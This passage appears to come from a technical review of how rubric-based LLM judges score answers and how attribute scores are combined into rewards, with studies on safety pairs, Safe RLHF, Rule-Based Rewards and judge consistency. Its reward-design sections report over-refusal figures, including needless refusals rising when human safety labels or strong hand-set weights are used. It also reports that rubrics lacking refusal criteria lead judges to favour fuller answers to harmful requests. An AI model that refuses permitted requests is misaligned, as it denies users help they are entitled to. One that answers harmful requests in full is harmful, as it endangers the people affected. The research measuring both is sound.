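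The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult ones, such as those where the rejected answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, two of the judges in the table did clearly worse than chance. Better generation methods haven't closed the gap on these pairs. Tkachenko and colleagues reached only 59.8% on the same benchmark, even after leaving out pairs with nearly equal scores.

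Generated rubrics can also make a judge less accurate than it was with no rubric. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly on 56.0% of the science and mathematics pairs without a rubric, but on 47.2% with rubrics from the CheckEval method. The same method raised its accuracy on chat from 26.5% to 57.3%, so an average over all domains would hide the loss.

### Safety pairs

The choice of rubric mattered most on the safety pairs, about 80 of the 1,147. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of them with rubrics it had generated by one method, and on 91.3% with the human rubrics. The two sets of rubrics therefore led to opposite choices on at least 66% of the safety pairs.

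An accuracy of 25% is well below the 50% expected by chance, so the judge consistently leaned towards the answer that people had rejected. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to explicit criteria about when to refuse, which the human rubrics included and the models tended to leave out. A rubric without such criteria may reward the more complete answer to a harmful request, much as the Safe RLHF helpfulness ranking does. If so, the two rubrics were measuring different things.

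Generated rubrics also sometimes did slightly worse on safety than no rubric. DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 33.8% without a rubric to 32.5% with one method and 31.3% with another. These drops amount to one or two of the 80 pairs, which is too few to mean much.

These figures concern which of two answers is better, so they don't show how often two graders designed to detect harm would disagree about whether a single answer is harmful. The definitions in the BeaverTails guide and the five-level harm rubric differ, which suggests that such graders would sometimes disagree.

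### Judges that write their own rubrics

When each judge writes its own rubric, disagreement between them could come from the judges or from the rubrics. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, tried to separate the two by varying how much of the rubric the judges shared. They used 100 writing tasks in English and Chinese, from fiction to financial reports. The judges were Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

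In the main experiment, the judges used a shared checklist for each task to score answers from 32 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. On individual answers, the average Pearson correlation between judges was only 0.72, so averaging over many tasks had hidden much of their disagreement.

The researchers then had each judge write its own rubric. The judge first described the type of text and the biases that might affect it, then wrote five criteria for the task and scored the answer on each. In a second version, all three judges used the same five criterion names (content, style, structure, language and creativity), but each still set its own standards for high and low scores. In two further versions, the judges shared complete rubrics.

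The table shows the correlations for answers by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, the two models whose answers the judges scored. The last two columns cover only Gemini and GPT because the researchers report no other pair for the rubrics Claude wrote.

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1, all pairs | Qwen3-235B, all pairs | DeepSeek-R1, Gemini and GPT | Qwen3-235B, Gemini and GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
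| Nothing | 0.224 | 0.254 | 0.281 | 0.189 |
| Five names only | 0.543 | 0.702 | 0.588 | 0.680 |
| A full rubric written by Claude | – | – | 0.606 | 0.649 |
| A full rubric prepared in advance and reused | 0.589 | 0.591 | 0.420 | 0.308 |

Sharing the five names raised the average correlation from about 0.24 to 0.62. Song and colleagues conclude that rubric structure accounts for about 62% of the agreement, which matches the 0.38 rise divided by 0.62. They argue that shared rubrics inflate agreement by leading judges to reward the same superficial features, such as fluency and formatting. If so, much of the reported agreement between language-model judges reflects the shared rubric more than a shared understanding of quality.

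The paper's main example is an investor pitch for a Chinese education company. With the ordinary checklist, Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude gave it 9.3. After each judge had written down relevant knowledge and its own rubric, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, partly because the pitch ignored China's 2021 restrictions on private tutoring. Gemini still gave 9.9. The example shows that judges can agree on a high score and miss a serious problem. However, it is not clear-cut, because the paper's excerpt describes a school-tutoring business, which the restrictions banned, while Claude's and GPT's comments in the appendix describe a vocational-education company that fails to discuss the restrictions.

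A simpler explanation is that shared names lead the judges to score the same qualities. Suppose one judge scores a horror story for dread and ambiguity, and another scores it for plot and grammar. Their totals could correlate weakly even if both judges were accurate. If both scored the same five qualities, their agreement should rise without any shared bias. The low figure of 0.24 would then reflect how different the rubrics were, and the higher figures wouldn't be inflated.

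The experiment with shared names can't easily distinguish between these explanations, because it changed both the kind of criteria and whether the judges shared them. The shared names were generic, while the judges' own criteria were specific to the task, such as "Atmospheric Dread Construction" for a Gothic story. Judges may agree more about generic qualities.

The rubrics written by Claude help distinguish the two explanations because they were both shared and specific to the task. Gemini and GPT agreed about as well with these rubrics as with the generic names. High agreement therefore doesn't require generic criteria, which fits the simpler explanation, although shared scoring descriptions may also have helped. Neither explanation fits the last row of the table well, where Gemini and GPT used identical rubrics but their correlations were only 0.42 and 0.31. Song and colleagues suggest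 that rubrics reused so rigidly were a poor fit for some tasks.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same method of independent rubrics gives average correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 for the two models, instead of 0.22 and 0.25, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Starting from the higher figures, sharing names would add only 0.12 and 0.17, instead of 0.32 and 0.45. The two models had the highest average scores of the 32, and even with the ordinary checklist, judges agreed relatively poorly about their answers, so the effect may be smaller for weaker models.

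Song and colleagues also argue that the overall fall in agreement must reflect real differences of judgment, because extra noise would have lowered agreement in every domain. Knowledge-based rubrics raised agreement by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing, but lowered it by 0.06 for literature. However, the paper also reports an average fall of 0.18 at the same setting, with finance and politics between these extremes. It is hard to see how those domain results produce such a large overall fall, so the argument is weak without a fuller breakdown.

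Human scores for the same answers would be the deciding evidence. If shared names merely encourage judges to reward polish, the judges should agree more with each other without agreeing more with careful human readers. If shared names help the judges answer the same question, their scores should also move closer to those of people asked that question. Song and colleagues have no human scores and acknowledge that they can't say which method is more accurate.

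## How combining attribute scores changes which answer wins

Two instruments can give identical scores on every attribute and still disagree about which answer is better if they use different aggregation rules. An aggregation rule turns several attribute scores into one score or ranking. In the example about household cleaners, Answer A, the full explanation with warnings, scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. Answer B, the referral to a poison line, scores 2 and 5, so which answer wins depends on the aggregation rule.

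### The weight at which the winner changes

The most common rule is a weighted average. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$S_A = 5w + 3(1-w) = 3 + 2w, \qquad S_B = 2w + 5(1-w) = 5 - 3w$$

Answer A leads by $5w - 2$, so it wins only when $w$ is above 0.4. Two developers who agree on all four scores will still choose different answers if one sets $w$ at 0.5 and the other sets it at 0.35.

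The threshold for $w$, the weight on helpfulness, differs from pair to pair. If one answer leads by $a$ points on helpfulness and the other leads by $b$ points on harmlessness, the more helpful answer wins when $w$ is above $b/(a+b)$. Moving $w$ from 0.5 to 0.35 reverses only the pairs whose threshold lies between those values. A change in weights can therefore determine which answer wins in a particular disputed pair while leaving most rankings unchanged.

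Some pairs have no threshold because one answer wins under every set of positive weights. This happens when that answer is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance. Otherwise, unless the two answers tie on every attribute, each is better on some attribute and wins if that attribute gets nearly all the weight, so the winner depends on the weights.

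One answer is less likely to dominate the other when more attributes are scored. If scores on different attributes were independent and never tied, one answer would score higher on every attribute in half of all pairs with two attributes, but in only one pair in 16 with five. Scores on real attributes tend to rise and fall together, so dominance is more common than these figures suggest.

### The number of attributes as a hidden weight

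A developer who averages all the attributes has still chosen a weight for helpfulness. Splitting helpfulness into four attributes and leaving harmlessness as one gives helpfulness four fifths of the total weight, so $w$ is 0.8 and A wins by 4.6 to 2.6. With one attribute for helpfulness and three for harmlessness, $w$ is 0.25 and B wins by 4.25 to 3.5.

This calculation assumes that each attribute takes the score of its parent, so A gets a 3 on all three harmlessness attributes. In practice, these might cover hateful language, privacy and dangerous detail, and A would probably lose marks only for the last. With harmlessness scores of 5, 5 and 3, A averages 4.5 to B's 4.25 and wins after all. An extra attribute can change which answer wins only if the two answers score differently on it.

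*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations between five rubric criteria over 210 attempts at consulting tasks. The correlations average about 0.60, which suggests that the criteria measure two or three underlying qualities rather than five. The highest, 0.74, is between data integrity and correct execution, so averaging the five scores probably counts some faults twice.

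Real rubrics can also have far more criteria for some attributes than for others. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses a set of research tasks with 3,934 criteria, of which 2,048 concern factual accuracy and 475 concern citations. If every criterion counted equally, accuracy would have more than four times the weight of citations. But these rubrics have explicit weights, some of them negative, so the counts alone don't determine the result.

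One remedy is to fix each category's weight before dividing it among its criteria. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a financial spreadsheet benchmark with 129 criteria, does this. If a criterion doesn't apply to a task, its weight goes to other criteria in the same category. In the cleaning example, giving each parent half the weight keeps A ahead under either decomposition if each attribute takes its parent's score.

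Explicit weights can be wrong too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compares the weights in human-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion is. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed the comparison, less necessary criteria tended to have higher weights.

### Rules other than a fixed weighted average

The table applies six rules to the same two answers.

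| Rule | A wins if | B wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Helpfulness has a weight above 0.4 | Helpfulness has a weight below 0.4 |
| Minimum harmlessness score, then helpfulness | The minimum is 3 or lower | The minimum is 4 or 5 |
| Strict priority | Helpfulness comes first | Harmlessness comes first |
| Pareto dominance | Never | Never |
| Limit on average harm | The penalty is below 1.5 per point of harm | The penalty is above 1.5 per point of harm |
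| Weights that depend on the prompt | This prompt gives helpfulness more than 0.4 | This prompt gives helpfulness less than 0.4 |

A **minimum score** for harmlessness prevents a very helpful answer from making up for serious harm, but small scoring errors near the cutoff can change which answer wins. With a minimum of 4, B wins because A scores 3. With one more point, A would have passed and won easily on helpfulness. Once an answer meets the minimum, a higher harmlessness score doesn't improve its ranking.

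Under **strict priority**, a high score on the second quality can't make up for a lower score on the first. If harmlessness comes first, an answer that scores 5 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness loses to one that scores 1 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness. BeaverTails uses a coarser version of this rule, ranking safe answers above unsafe ones.

**Pareto dominance** does not rank A against B. It is the most cautious of these rules because it ranks a pair only when the same answer wins under every positive weighting. A developer who needs a winner for every pair must therefore add another rule.

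A **constraint on harm** is the approach in Safe RLHF, which has separate labels for the two qualities. Dai and colleagues train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They first state the goal as the greatest possible helpfulness with no answer's cost above zero, which would work like a minimum score. Guaranteeing this for every possible answer is difficult, so they limit the average cost instead. Training then maximises

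$$J_R - \lambda J_C$$

where $J_R$ is average helpfulness, $J_C$ is average cost relative to the limit, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that rises when the model's answers exceed the limit and falls when they are within it.

The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, can change during training. Suppose harm is the number of points below 5 for harmlessness, so A has 2 points of harm and B has none. A's penalised score is $5 - 2\lambda$ and B's is 2. With $\lambda$ at 1, A wins by 3 to 2. If the model's other answers become too harmful and training raises $\lambda$ to 2, B wins by 2 to 1, even though neither answer has changed. A limit on the average can also allow a mixture of answers. For example, a model that had to average at least 4 for harmlessness could give A to half its users and B to the other half.

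A limit needs a score with a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Dai and colleagues use the safe and unsafe labels to set that zero. They add a term to their cost model's loss that pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

**Weights that depend on the prompt** let a developer put more weight on harmlessness for a dangerous question than for a request to edit a poem. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, learn such weights from preference pairs. Their method keeps a bank of criteria and compares two answers with

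$$F(x, y_a, y_b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, y_a, y_b)$$

where $z_i$ shows which answer the judge prefers on criterion $i$ and by how much, $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to prompt $x$. A small network sets $\alpha_i(x)$ from the words of the prompt and makes it zero for irrelevant criteria. The reward model ArmoRM also learns weights that vary with the prompt.

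On the difficult pairs in RubricBench, Sun and colleagues' method chose the answer people preferred 82.8% of the time. The same judge reached 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% with human rubrics. The method changes both the criteria and the weights, so we can't tell from the gain how much the weights contributed. On the safety pairs, the method reached 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for human rubrics.

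### How much the choice of weights affects accuracy

Better weights don't always produce better rankings. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of weighting the same criteria and judge's marks, using material from RubricBench and the medical benchmark HealthBench. The simplest gave each criterion an importance from 1 to 5. The other three passed weights down through a tree of categories, adjusted them for correlations between criteria, or did both.

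Accuracy across the methods ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another. No alternative consistently beat the simplest method. Adjusting for correlations, which should help if overlapping criteria are a serious problem, lowered accuracy by 1 point with the first judge and raised it by 0.27 points with the second. Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than how they are combined.

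That is a reasonable conclusion about these four methods, but methods with similar accuracy can choose different winners. With the first judge, the simplest method was right on 73.2% of pairs and the plain tree on 72.6%, so they could have chosen different winners on anywhere from 0.6% to 54.2% of pairs. The true figure is probably towards the low end, since both methods used the same marks. All four methods are weighted averages, so the experiment doesn't test rules that require a minimum score or give one attribute strict priority. It also doesn't isolate a shift between helpfulness and harmlessness as large as the one from 0.8 to 0.25.

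### Reward gain imbalance

Equally weighted criteria don't have equal influence if the judge leaves a wider gap between good and bad answers on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge rarely gives low marks for harmlessness and scores A a 4 instead of a 3. A's lead becomes $4w - 1$, and the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The judge still ranks the answers the same way on both qualities, but harmlessness now has less effect on the combined score.

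Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this effect in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, using judges that answer "Yes" or "No" to each criterion. The score $D_k$ for criterion $k$ is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No", so it also reflects the judge's confidence. The criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, is the judge's average score for answers that actually meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, meeting criterion $k$ raises the expected total by $\Delta_k/K$, so criteria with larger gains affect the total more.

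The difference between the total scores of two answers, $i$ and $j$, then splits exactly into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{criteria met}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

Here $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if answer $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, $S_i$ is the number of criteria that answer $i$ meets, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. The term $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the distance between answer $i$'s score on criterion $k$ and the judge's average score on that criterion for answers with the same value of $Y_{ik}$.

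Suppose three criteria have gains of 3, 3 and 9. One answer meets the first two, and another meets only the third. Meeting more criteria puts the first answer ahead by 1.67 points, but the imbalance term is −2.67. With no residual, the first answer loses by 1 point.

Fan and colleagues used two datasets to measure how often the answer that met more criteria also had the higher total score. PointRubric comes from Xie and colleagues' work on small judges, and RubricHub-6 has six answers to each prompt and 16 criteria. The table shows the results.

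| Judge and dataset | Imbalance favours the better answer | Imbalance favours the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 99.00% | 86.44% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 97.24% | 75.71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 98.08% | 94.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 98.26% | 89.90% |

Errors are much more common when the imbalance favours the worse answer, especially with Mistral-7B, the weaker judge. "Better" here means meeting more criteria, which assumes that every criterion deserves equal weight. The test also depends on the labels, which for RubricHub-6 came from a model's review rather than from people.

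Fan and colleagues rescaled each criterion to equalize the gains, using the true labels, and the rankings got worse. The share of prompts with every answer in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26% for Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99% to 21.95% for Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. They attribute this to noise, which rescaling also magnifies. Dividing by a gain of 3 leaves three times as much noise as dividing by a gain of 9. A small gain may mean that the judge can't assess the criterion well, in which case it makes sense to give that criterion less influence.

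They therefore limit extreme scores instead. Their method sorts the scores for one prompt into a low group and a high group, and uses the groups' medians as a floor and a ceiling. In the example with three criteria, if the floor were 0 and the ceiling 4, the score of 9 would fall to 4, and the answer that met two criteria would win by 6 to 4 before averaging. The method raised the share of fully correct orders in all four settings, by between 0.5 and 5.1 percentage points, but most misranked groups stayed misranked.

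The same experiments show that an importance weight may not work as intended, because a criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. PointRubric assigns a weight of 3 to hard criteria and 1 to soft ones. Using these official weights instead of equal ones lowered the share of correct orders in four of ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. This is surprising because the test used the official weights to calculate the correct order. Weights learned from labelled data did better than equal weights in nine of the ten settings.

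### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Fan and colleagues trained their learned weights with a loss from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). That paper describes an early system from OpenAI that adds rubric-like rules to a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

The rules consist of short yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities, together with probabilities for broader classes such as "ideal", become features $\phi_i$ in a weighted sum:

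$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness reward. The desired behaviour depends on the prompt. Some requests call for a plain refusal, some for a sympathetic one and others for compliance, and each type has its own weights.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The rules determine the correct order. For each pair in which answer $y_a$ should rank above answer $y_b$, the loss is

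$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

which is zero only if the better answer leads by at least 1 point. If the helpfulness model gives a burglary plan 3 points more than a refusal, the rules must give the refusal at least 4 points more than the plan to bring the loss to zero. The weights therefore depend on the reward model they are meant to correct, and a developer who replaces that model should fit them again. This takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response appear to be enough.

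Members of the research team compared three trained models without knowing which had written each answer. The model trained only for helpfulness avoided unsafe content 93.6% of the time and needless refusals 98.1% of the time. Adding human safety labels to its training data raised the first figure to 100% but lowered the second to 84.7%. With Rule-Based Rewards, the figures were 97.3% and 97.0%. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal, so the small differences in safety are less certain than the difference in needless refusals.

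A further test kept the rules and replaced the fitted weights with weights that the researchers set by hand. This is more direct evidence that aggregation matters than the accuracy figures from Qian and colleagues, because it measures the behaviour of the trained models. In smaller models, the fitted weights produced 94.5% safe answers and 6.3% needless refusals. Strong hand-set weights produced 98.6% and 12.3%. Weights one tenth as strong produced 96.2% and 9.7%, but only 2.9% of refusals had the ideal style, compared with 76.7% for the fitted weights. (The paper's appendix appears to swap two column headings, and these figures follow its text.)

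The response type the system assigns to a prompt matters as much as the weights. The rules penalise B for refusing if the system classifies the cleaning question as one to answer, but they penalise A if it classifies the question as a request for criminal advice. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the automatic labels for compliance and 90% of those for a plain refusal. Where they disagreed, the human labels would have applied different weights to the same answer.

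In OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company says it had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. It later described a different rule for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiply them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

If helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is, whereas if they are added, a large enough helpfulness reward can outweigh the penalty for harm. Yuan and colleagues report that their method, which multiplies the scores, improved helpfulness and also improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. However, their controlled comparison replaced the whole safety-training procedure, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement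 came from multiplying the scores.

On this scale, answer A in the cleaning example scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while answer B scores 0.25 and 1. A wins with a combined score of 0.5 to B's 0.25. But Yuan and colleagues also count an answer as helpful if it declines and offers a constructive alternative, as B does. If that raised B's helpfulness to 0.75, B would win by 0.75 to 0.5 under the same rule.

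## How faithfully a judge applies a rubric

The attribute scores that aggregation rules combine depend on how a judge reads the rubric. Researchers can test whether the judge follows the rubric by reversing a criterion's meaning, which should change the verdict, or by changing only the presentation, such as the wording, order or numbering, which should not.

### Reversing a criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 conversations from the medical benchmark HealthBench and collected answers from two small models, Gemma and LLaMA. They used Mistral-7B to rewrite the benchmark's criteria to ask for the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then marked the same answers against both the original and the reversed criteria.

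The judge's verdict flipped, as it should have, for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. Bagaria and colleagues name only one judge, a small 7-billion-parameter model, and tested no stronger one, so these figures apply only to that model.

In most of the failures, the judge marked both the criterion and its reverse "not met". It did this for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of LLaMA's. These verdicts contradict each other only if the two versions are exact opposites. For example, an answer that never mentions a drug meets neither "advises the patient to stop the drug" nor "advises the patient to keep taking the drug", so both "not met" verdicts are correct. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversals by hand, but they don't report how many allowed an answer to meet neither version.

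In another test, Mistral-7B wrote two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge marked both answers correctly in 37.7% of pairs, marked both incorrectly in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. About 60% of the individual verdicts were correct.

In this second test the judge marked about half the answers "met", so it did not simply default to "not met". That makes it more likely that many answers in the first test met neither version. The second test is therefore better evidence that this judge applies criteria poorly, although Mistral-7B may not have followed its instructions in some answers.

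### Reversing the numbers on a scale

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept a rubric's descriptions of quality but reversed their numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. Subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it to the usual scale. A judge that gives an answer 4 on the usual scale should give it 2 on the reversed one. If it gives 4 again, the score converts to 2, which rates the same answer as poor instead of good.

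Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so Kim and colleagues also ran each judge twice on the usual scale. They measure the effect of reversal as

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of identical scores in the two ordinary runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of identical scores between an ordinary run and the converted reversed run.

Subtracting the score changes that also occur in an ordinary repeat matters when comparing judges. On a set of 1,600 summaries, Gemma-4-31B kept 80.8% of its scores after reversal and GPT-5.4 kept 81.9%. In an ordinary repeat, Gemma kept 97.7% and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered the share of unchanged scores by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

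The full experiment used seven judges and five benchmarks, which included summaries, chat and safety. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30. With a five-point scale, agreement fell most for GPT-4o-mini on summaries, by 24.9 points. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had larger drops than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

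Reversing the scale can change a judge's scores while leaving them almost as consistent. On a subset of the summaries, GPT-4o-mini agreed with itself 90% of the time on the usual scale and 87% on the reversed one, but only 65% of the time between the two.

These results don't show that ordinary scores are wrong, because the usual scale matches a judge's tendency to treat higher numbers as better. The risk is greater for rubrics in which low numbers are good, such as the five-level harm rubric, where level 1 is the safest. A judge that still treats higher numbers as better could give a safe refusal a high harm score. When Kim and colleagues divided the benchmark of general tasks by capability, safety was the second most affected.

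Averaging the ordinary and converted scores reduces the dependence on direction. Compared with a single ordinary run, averaging raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, though usually by about 0.02 or less on Kendall's tau. It also doubles the number of calls to the judge.

### Rewording and reordering

A rubric's wording and the order of its criteria can also affect scores. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score essays, summaries and short texts generated from data. They used each rubric in its original form, with its criteria in reverse order, and paraphrased.

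Agreement with human scores shifted less for the researchers' method than for methods that gave the judge the raw rubric. The researchers' method turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, requires evidence from the text, and then adjusts the scores to match the distribution of human scores. Its advantage was smaller for the texts generated from data, whose rubric was already short and clear. The adjustment probably accounts for some of the stability, since it can hide a general rise or fall in the judge's scores.

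Rewording a rubric can also change which of two judges is stricter. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ranked 11 judges by strictness on student essays before and after rewording the rubric. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.89 for Portuguese essays and 0.56 for English ones. Ignoring ties, this means about 6% of pairs of judges changed order in Portuguese and 22% in English.

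### Scoring criteria together or one at a time

A developer can send a judge ten criteria in ten separate calls or in one. A single call is cheaper, but the verdict on one criterion may then depend on which others are in the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. The table shows the paper's results on HealthBench, with up to ten criteria per answer. The middle columns compare each judge's verdicts from separate calls with its verdicts from a single call, and the last two compare each set of verdicts with GPT-4.1's.

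| Judge | Criteria with the same verdict | Answers with every verdict the same | Separate verdicts matching GPT-4.1 | Joint verdicts matching GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 8% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% | 83.0% | 81.5% |

For Qwen3-32B, 88.7% of the verdicts stayed the same, but only 36% of answers kept every verdict. Long rubrics explain this difference, because if changes were independent, 88.7% agreement per criterion would leave about 36% of answers unchanged on a rubric with eight or nine criteria. The test set had only 50 answers, so 36% is 18 of them. Chance variation explains little of the disagreement, because repeated runs of each model agreed at least 98% of the time.

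Reordering the list of criteria changed Qwen3-32B's verdicts nearly as often as adding criteria from unrelated conversations did. The model gave the same verdict on 90.0% of criteria after reordering and on 89.2% after the additions. On a set of science questions with a five-level scale, the average difference between its scores for criteria judged separately and together rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

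Changes on different criteria can cancel out in the total. In one example, Qwen3-14B scored an answer to a question about business ethics. When it scored each criterion separately, it gave the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. When it scored all three together, it gave 4, 2 and 4. Both totals are 10, so a developer who looked only at the total would see no change.

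The two larger judges matched GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they scored criteria separately, but the two smaller ones matched it more often when they scored them together, so the table doesn't show that separate scoring is more accurate. Matching GPT-4.1 is also limited evidence of accuracy, because it is a language model, not a physician. Scoring related criteria together may even help, since they can provide context for each other. Huynh and colleagues' work on instruction-following is stronger evidence for separate calls, because the judges' agreement with human experts fell sharply when the judges answered every question in one call.

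Training can reduce interference without improving accuracy. The same paper trains judges to reason about each criterion in a joint call as they would in a separate one. After this training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench matched its separate ones 87.4% of the time, up from 81.9%, but their agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%.

### Halo

Halo is the tendency of a judge's assessment of one attribute to influence its scores on others. A judge that scores an essay highly for fluency might also overrate its argument.

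Correlated attribute scores alone don't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often occur together. For example, students who argue well also tend to write well. In the consulting tasks discussed earlier, even a judge with no halo effect could give correlated scores for data integrity and correct execution, since an agent that corrupts its data will usually get the wrong result.

Sunkavalli audited 12 judges, including Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova models, to try to separate halo from real differences in quality. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any scores. The judges gave 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam up to 200 points on each of five skills.

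A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the skill. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between the prediction errors, or residuals, for different skills. For example, if the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument and a judge gives 160 for both, each residual is +40. If a judge's residuals regularly rise and fall together, halo is a possible cause.

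The judges' raw scores for different skills correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. After the adjustment, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.26, so much of the raw correlation reflected the essays themselves.

In the pre-registered comparison, the judges appeared to have more halo than trained people, whose pooled figure was 0.15. However, those people had scored English essays with different rubrics. Sunkavalli therefore added a check in which 11 of the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed. On one set of essays, the judges' halo ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

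Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved, partly because the check came after the first result was known. The measure is also unstable. The same human raters' halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model used only human scores, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges' scores.

One possible reason is that the 11 judges outnumber the two people and so dominate the estimate of each essay's quality. A person who rates an essay higher than the judges do will then have positive residuals on several traits, even after considering each trait carefully. If so, the check exaggerates human halo and makes the judges look better by comparison.

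A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence about how to reduce halo. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score the same Portuguese essays with a separate call for each skill. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Differences in essay quality can't explain the drop because the essays and judges stayed the same.

### Differences in strictness

Two judges can rank answers similarly but differ greatly in strictness. On the Portuguese essays, which were scored on a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, while the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

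Trained people can differ much less in strictness than model judges do. On the English essays, the most lenient and strictest judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two human raters differed by about 1%. Strictness can also change when a developer updates a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Judges can differ in the same way when their scores are used to train another model. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash use the same rubrics to rate 25,600 answers from a model in training. The ratings differed enough to count as a dispute for 25.35% of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of those disputes.

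A steady difference in strictness could produce such a lopsided result even if the gap varied from answer to answer. An average gap of about 0.8 points on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6, would produce both percentages if the gaps follow a normal distribution and a dispute means a gap of more than 1.2 points, the cutoff in the main medical experiments. The 99.61% figure covers only the disputed answers, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4o-mini was more generous on nearly every answer.

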